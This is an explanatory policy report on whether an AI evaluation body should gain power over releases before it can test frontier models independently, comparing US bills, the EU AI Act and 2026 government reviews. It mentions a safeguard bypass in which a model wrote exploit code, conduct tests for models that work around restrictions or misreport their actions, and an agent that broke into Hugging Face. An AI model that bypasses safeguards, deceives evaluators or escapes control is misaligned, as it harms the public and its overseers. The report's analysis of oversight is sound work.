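# Should an independent AI evaluation body control market access before it can evaluate without the labs' help?

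## What would an AI evaluation body with power over releases do?

An AI evaluation body is an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their most capable models and writes or applies the standards those models must meet. In mid-2026 the heads of three of these companies (or "labs"), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each set out a plan for outside scrutiny before release. All three plans would let some authority limit access to models it judges too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The plans differ over who would hold this power and when it would begin.

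A new body would start with very little of its own, and would probably need the labs to hand over their models, pay many of its costs and help write its tests. Its advocates therefore have to choose whether to give it legal power over releases at once, while it still depends on the companies it judges, or to keep it advisory until it can work without their help. Nobody had settled the matter by early December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the labs' calls for regulation that autumn had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

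### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, answer a question about virology, write software and, once a developer connects it to tools, work through a long task on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were frontier models in the summer of 2026. Each law or proposal draws its own line between frontier models and the rest. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that give every model a comparable score. His proposed body would choose the benchmarks and update them as models improve.

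If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that needed a review one year could fall below it the next, even though its dangerous abilities haven't changed. Hassabis would exempt every model below the threshold to spare start-ups and universities the burden. But Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and customise.

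Evaluators assess a model in several ways before release. Capability tests check for the most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Evaluators often want the developer's protections switched off for these tests, because otherwise a model that refuses a task can look the same as one that can't do it.

To test safeguards, the evaluator uses the version of the model that customers will get and tries to extract what the developer meant to block. Researchers at Amazon did this to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic, as TechCentral reported, they got past a safeguard simply by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

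Conduct tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The evaluator gives the model a task, tools and restrictions, then checks whether it worked around the restrictions or misreported its actions. Hassabis lists attempts to bypass guardrails and signs of deception among the things to look for. He also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, which would make these tests easier to run.

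### From a test result to a gate

Suppose that a model completes 30 of 100 simulated break-ins (the numbers are invented). This test result alone does not determine what the company must do. A standard sets the level of risk that requires action. For instance, it might require a model that completes more than 20 break-ins to have protections that skilled attackers cannot defeat within a week. A gate is a legal rule that no company may release the model until a named body has cleared it.

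People can agree on a result and still disagree about the standard for judging it, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how severe the finding was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. Neither side could appeal to a published standard because none existed.

Test results are now fairly easy to get. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test their models before release and bring in third parties, but he complains that the tests may have no consequences.

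### A scale of powers

A body at the weak end of the scale publishes its findings and lets customers, investors and legislators decide how to respond. The accord that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weaker in one respect, because the outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document has no penalties, no supervising agency, no government certification and no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could still punish a lab that breaks its public promises.

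A stronger body can require access. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over providers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and information. Its AI Office can also request access to the model itself, through an API (an interface that lets outside software query the model) or other means, including source code. Providers who refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

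A body with more power could require fixes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may tell a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about harm on a European scale. Its strongest powers under the article are to make a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

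Blocking a release falls between requiring fixes and ordering withdrawal, and it works differently from both. An authority has to act to withdraw a model, so if it lacks the staff or the evidence, the model stays on sale. If release requires approval, the model waits until the authority acts, so a slow or understaffed body delays every lab unless the law counts a missed deadline as approval. A weak evaluator is therefore a problem for the public under a withdrawal power and for the labs under an approval requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes testing and auditing one of five principles for US legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposal includes government authority to block models it deems unsafe.

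The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force the withdrawal of an AI model without any evaluation law. The Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls days after launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. But as TechCentral points out, no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For these open models, only a decision before release can be effective.

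Binding power here means legal authority to stop, delay or set conditions on a release, including authority to require fixes or order a model's withdrawal. It does not include the power to require access, because a body can compel a lab to open its model for inspection and still have no say over whether the lab sells it.

### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he published his essay. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day leadership to become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported. He would model the evaluation body on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms under government supervision.

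The body Hassabis describes would write the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that touch national security. It would revise its evaluations perhaps every quarter, dropping benchmarks that are outdated or too easy. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to compete for "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, which his essay did not mention.

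Labs would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This seems to set a maximum but no minimum, so a lab that shared a model three days before launch would arguably comply. Later, frontier models would have to pass the assessment before deployment in the US market, whether open or closed and regardless of country of origin. Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and a condition on US deployment gives it little leverage over a company that doesn't need American customers.

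OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, whose companies the plan would regulate, all praised it. By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), grew out of the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that this version would start without government oversight, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remained undefined. But the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His charge is close to what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator's decisions toward its own interests.

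Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, had a different objection, to voluntary schemes in general. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," TechCentral quoted him as saying. He argued that international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. If he is right, the first stage of the Hassabis plan can do little except prepare for the second, so it matters a great deal when the second begins.

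Hassabis does not say whether the body must have its own held-out tests, whose contents developers never see, before the duty to pass begins. He writes that the body would at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the labs, but should "eventually" have the technical capacity to create held-out tests itself. He also writes that the duty "could quickly follow" once the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", but does not say who would decide that it is, or on what evidence.

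Hassabis's timetable most naturally suggests that the body would gain power over releases before it became independent of the labs. He uses "quickly" for the duty and "eventually" for the held-out tests. He also told Axios that he wanted the body at work within months, and warned that within 18 months open-source models could carry grave cyber, biological and nuclear risks. But the text also permits the reading that the held-out tests must come first. Hassabis wants them in order to prevent overfitting, which happens when a developer trains a model so closely on known tests that its score no longer reflects how it behaves elsewhere, and a protocol open to overfitting is hardly robust. Because the protocol would be revised quarterly, proof that the spring version was robust would not automatically apply to the autumn one.

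### What independence would require

Held-out tests would make an evaluation body independent in only one respect. A body needs access, money, people, tests and computing power to judge a model, and its capacity to do so is independent to the extent that the companies it evaluates cannot withhold, shape or withdraw any of these.

Access is the clearest case. Under voluntary review, a lab can refuse to share a model, share it late or share a restricted version. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" inside their companies, but thezvi argues that neither has fully provided it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. An evaluation body needs a law that compels access, like the one the EU has passed, because it cannot solve this problem by waiting and becoming more skilled. A body that is otherwise advisory could hold that power.

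Who can cut off the body's funding may matter more than where the funding comes from. A levy that companies must pay by law, at a rate they do not set, gives them less leverage than a contribution they renew each year. Hassabis does not specify which he has in mind.

Evaluators need technical knowledge that is found largely inside the labs. A lab has some influence over the verdicts of evaluators who used to work there, expect to return, or depend on it for their next contract. The White House accord has this weakness because it lets each lab choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

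Tests raise the overfitting problem. In addition, a body that relies on a lab's advice about what to test will tend to find the dangers the lab had already thought of. Computing power affects the tests as well as the budget, because evaluators have to run a large model many times. If they must do so on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to limit the number of runs or see the questions, in which case a held-out test will not stay secret for long.

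A real body would be stronger in some of these than in others, so "dependent" and "independent" are two ends of a range. The table below simplifies them to two categories, which leaves two possible routes through it. The body gains binding power first under an early mandate (down, then right) and independence first under a deferred mandate (right, then down).

| | Dependent capacity | Independent capacity |
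|---|---|---|
| **Advisory power** | Start of both routes. Labs supply models, money and expertise, and may ignore the advice. | Deferred mandate, halfway. The body can judge a model unaided, but a lab may still release it. |
| **Binding power** | Early mandate, halfway. The body can stop a release, but needs the labs' help to decide whether it should. | End of both routes. The body can judge a model unaided and stop its release. |

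Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block models from the day it opens. That design takes the early route unless the agency could somehow start with its own tests, staff and computers. The White House accord is in the top left cell and has no provision for moving out of it. Hassabis would also start in that cell, and his essay is compatible with either route out of it.

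## How do current bills and laws order power and independence?

By early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills that would give a federal authority power over AI releases, but it had passed none of them. The three that stand out are the MONITOR Act in the Senate, a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill now under revision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find much the same structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. Their comparison does not mention any requirement that the regulator show it can evaluate models without the labs' help before it blocks anything.

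Any of these bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when this Congress ends, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But President Trump can still veto bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

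The table compares the main designs. A dash marks a point on which the sources discussed below describe no rule.

| Design and status | Who tests, and who pays | Who can block a release | When the power or duty begins | Independence required first | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** (Senate bill) | Private verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | – | – | The model waits, unless the law counts silence as approval |
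| **SAFE AI Act** (House discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Evaluators work for the government | – |
| **FRONTIER Act** as introduced (House bill) | Private verifiers with a Commerce licence; developers may pay their compliance auditors | Commerce Secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" | Rules for verifiers within 180 days; first compliance audits after about a year | Verifiers must show independence from the AI industry | Release needs no approval |
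| **FRONTIER Act** as revised (outline of 19 November) | Private verifiers, with added audits of AI systems that help build AI | The government | – | – | Release needs no approval |
| **American AI Security Act** (House bill) | National Security Agency | The government; release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations | Once Commerce has written the rules | Testing by a government agency | The developer may release |
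| **Anthropic's draft** (private draft) | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | – | Registration | Release goes ahead |
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | The AI Office, or outside experts | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | Outside experts must be independent of model providers | The model stays on sale |
| **Illinois SB 315** (enacted) | Independent auditors check compliance | Nobody | Audits from 2028 | Auditors must be independent | Release does not wait |
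| **California SB 53** (in force) | Developers assess their own models | Nobody | Duties since January 2026 | None | No reviewer |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** (reported plan) | Auditors whom the body certifies; industry pays if it follows its model, FINRA | Not settled | Launch in late 2026 or early 2027 | No government supervision | – |

### Approval, suspension and court orders

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Two more radical plans would also require prior approval. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that had to approve qualifying models before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's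 National AI Charter Act, so far a framework and not a bill, would require federal approval for high-risk systems. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress's approval to operate at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, introduced by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would test each model before the company deployed it internally and before the company released it to the public.

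The internal test matters because a model can do damage before anyone can buy it. In July an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule about market access would not have covered that model. Even the SAFE rule might have applied too late, since OpenAI could have argued that testing a model comes before deploying it.

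SAFE also goes beyond single releases. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, would let companies release models without approval. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute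 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

Below that line, the bill has a softer standard. A developer achieves "acceptable levels" of mitigation when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Test scores alone can't determine whether a model meets this standard, because somebody has to decide what the benefits are worth and how much risk of mass death they justify. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

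Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. The draft uses the familiar harm thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

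Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Events in June partly support him. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market without going to a judge, and a law that made a court order the only way to halt a model could close that route. The law firm Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident at a leading lab has caused damage on the scale the draft requires. The threshold could still be met because it concerns foreseeable harm, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable without a past example to point to.

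Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for further requirements. According to Common Dreams, his 30 November outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Two bills would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, access to AI models before release, but they differ on how much power it would have over that release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access before a model's first release and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological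 or radiological weapons. Deployment would generally depend on the developer implementing the NSA's recommendations, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would also compel access, at least 21 days before release. But the developer would need no approval and would have no duty to fix what the NSA found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Warner's bill would therefore give a government evaluator access, which is one part of independent capacity, but no binding power.

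### Who does the testing

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to private "independent verification organisations", while SAFE would give it to the government. Gottheimer prefers the government because, he said in November, outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

FRONTIER has the most detailed rules on independence. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write licensing rules for verifiers, covering conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. An applicant would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and a way to keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that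 every element of its plan is adequate.

The licence would be fairly easy to lose. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a material change compromised the verifier's independence, or if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems and recommend fixes.

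These rules require the verifiers that examine the companies to have a licence and an adequate testing plan, but the verifiers cannot block anything. The Commerce Secretary can use an emergency power to stop a company without meeting either requirement. This division of labour may be sensible, since an elected government arguably ought to make the final decision. But the Secretary would still need evidence to act on, and the Under Secretary would need enough expertise within 180 days to judge whether somebody else's methods are adequate. Judging that may be nearly as hard as doing the tests.

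The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. The plan's gate would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so it would have no real force until the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute adds that the plan assumes a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

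These bills cover funding in less detail than testing. FRONTIER would make each large developer hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own published safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose the auditor and may pay it, so an auditor that wanted to be rehired would have a reason to be lenient. Jayapal's framework would, on paper, reduce this conflict of interest. Charter fees would fund a new federal authority, and high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities. A company that needs a charter to operate can't easily stop paying for it. However, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear who would pay.

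FRONTIER's coverage depends on size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The annual compliance audits would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifiers' deeper assessments would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators.

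The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though reviews of these thresholds would have to take gains in efficiency into account. Such gains let developers build a given capability with less computing power, which would normally be a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous model fell below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, only Congress could extend coverage to it.

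### Start dates and missed deadlines

If, for example, Congress passed both FRONTIER and SAFE on 1 March 2027, FRONTIER's licensing rules for verifiers would be due by late August, and large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and undergo a first compliance audit by March 2028. Most of SAFE's measures would start around September 2028, long after the end of the 18 months within which Hassabis expected open-source models to pose grave risks. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. The draft partly makes up for it by letting the Commerce Secretary use emergency orders almost immediately.

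So for well over a year, the Secretary could halt a model without the main testing system in place. The evidence would have to come from the company, a whistleblower, an outside researcher or CAISI's own inquiries. Emergency powers often work like this, and the delay would at least give the government time to hire evaluators. Still, the draft puts power before capacity more clearly than the other two do.

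The American AI Security Act has the clearest rule for late reviews. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed NSA would therefore delay a release by at most two months, and the public would bear the risk of any problems the agency had no time to find.

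The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, includes no reviews, so it avoids the problem of late ones. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably wouldn't have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

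FRONTIER's progress gives some idea of how long legislation takes. Its sponsors went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan then reworked the bill. She published an outline on 19 November but no bill text in the following week, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

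### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has already put binding powers over general-purpose models into law. The AI Act set the start date for the Commission's powers in advance, a year after the providers' own duties began, and did not require the Commission to pass a test of its capacity first. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 must be independent of every provider. As in FRONTIER, this condition applies to the evaluators, not to the authority that acts on their findings. Still, the Commission's right to request access makes it less dependent on the companies than a voluntary body would be.

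American states have instead relied on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers in California have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year later. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's survey of the new requirements. These audits check whether a company complies with its duties, so a company with a weak enough safety framework could pass with a dangerous model.

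Two other California bills deal with evaluators. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer could still release a model without a certificate, but having one would help it defend itself in some lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. Neither text would give an evaluator power over a release.

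CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around safety frameworks that companies adopt and publish. Whether the state versions survive depends on Congress. As introduced, FRONTIER would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office said it would federalise the frontier laws of all three states. Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. As of December, however, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Trahan now describes hers as "a federal floor". If the July version had passed quickly, it might have displaced the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

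### The labs' own Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body that would need no legislation, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to reports that Stan summarises, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight for it, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

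Without federal supervision, the Standards Authority would lack much of FINRA's power over its members. Federal law requires brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so a firm that leaves generally loses the right to deal with the public. A lab that left the Standards Authority would lose only a certificate. The founders could bind themselves by contract to accept the body's decisions, but they could also write a way out into the contract. The body could still become important if Congress later adopted its standards or if FRONTIER's verifiers used its tests, and the labs would then have shaped the evaluation system before the regulator had hired any evaluators.

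### Early mandate, deferred mandate or neither

MONITOR, SAFE, both versions of FRONTIER, the American AI Security Act and the EU AI Act are all early mandates, because each gives a public authority power over models without first establishing that the authority can judge them unaided. Some are earlier than others. The NSA would bring its own staff, clearances and a legal right of access, so it would start out less dependent than a new Commerce Department office that relied on private verifiers.

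SAFE's delayed power would take effect after 18 months whether or not CAISI had built its own tests, and its emergency power would be available sooner. The delay is therefore not a deferred mandate, which would tie the start of the power to a finding about the body's capacity. FRONTIER includes such a finding for verifiers, but it only allows them to assess companies, not to stop them.

Warner's Secure AI Act, the California and Illinois laws and the Standards Authority as reported are neither early nor delayed mandates, since none of them gives an evaluation body binding power now or at a later date. The AI Kill Switch Act is also neither, because its shutdown power does not depend on evaluation. Anthropic's draft is a borderline case. The Commerce Department could only ask a judge to stop a release, so by a strict definition the draft is neither. If the court and the department are counted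 as a single system, it is an early mandate with a very high threshold.

That leaves the deferred category empty. Hassabis's essay comes closest, if it is read as requiring held-out tests to come before the duty to pass, but no legislator has put that requirement in a bill.

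## What happened when the US government reviewed models before release in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced one frontier model off the market and delayed the general release of another. Congress had not required models to pass a review before release, and there was no published standard for them to meet. These two episodes are the closest the United States has come to trying an early mandate. The comparison is imperfect because a law would probably give companies written criteria and a right of appeal, which these companies lacked.

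### The executive order of 2 June

At the start of the month, official policy was to review models only if their developers agreed. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process. Classified tests would measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

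Labs would struggle to train models on classified questions, so these could have worked as held-out tests. But they would have covered only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never have qualified for review.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". President Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Senator Mark Warner called the final text a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that only a deadline had changed, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

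The disclaimer applied only to its own section. The Commerce Department kept its powers under export law, and it used them ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5

In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

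Three days after the launch, the government learned of the Amazon researchers' narrower bypass. The trade publication Capacity reported that officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

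The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

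The choice of law also determined the remedy. Export law restricts access by nationality, so the letter barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it had to switch both models off for everyone. An evaluation body might have chosen a narrower remedy, such as suspending the model's coding features until Anthropic fixed the safeguard.

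The evidence behind the order is hard to assess because the government kept it private. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the bypass to it only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit that caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, hardly any model on the market could meet the standard the government applied. Accounts differ even on basic facts, since Capacity names Mythos 5 as the model that the other company claimed to have broken.

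On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Commerce had pulled the model over. Strong safeguards can still have one serious hole, but nobody has published evidence that this was one.

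According to DW, Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The terms of the release did not include a test score. Lutnick also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" with US interests could include much besides safety.

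Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, lend them technical staff during testing and provide a "significant compute allocation" for their work. The dispute showed that the government could overrule a lab, but it also left the government's testers relying more heavily on that lab's staff and computers.

### The review of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, and two smaller models to a limited group of customers, roughly 20 partners according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limit, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

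Accounts differ on who chose the customers. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), officials approved access customer by customer. But OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

The government's only legal basis was a request, which OpenAI called voluntary. But the request came within two weeks of the order that had shut down its rival's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing could lead to something worse. The framework promised in the June order did not exist yet.

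OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Quartz reports that officials were concerned about the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, but does not list any tests or give a pass mark.

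OpenAI disclosed more about its own tests. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" cyber threshold that OpenAI had written into its safety framework.

The administration approved a broad release, and Sol reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The full review took longer, because officials had seen the model's capabilities before the preview, on a date OpenAI did not give. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Eastland and Cook report in Bloomberg's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request, but they do not describe the changes. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic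 considered the government's moves excessive.

Both reviews ended in under a month, which is quick for a government with no procedure. But senior officials handled each one personally, and they could hardly do that for every frontier release.

### Do releases now need approval?

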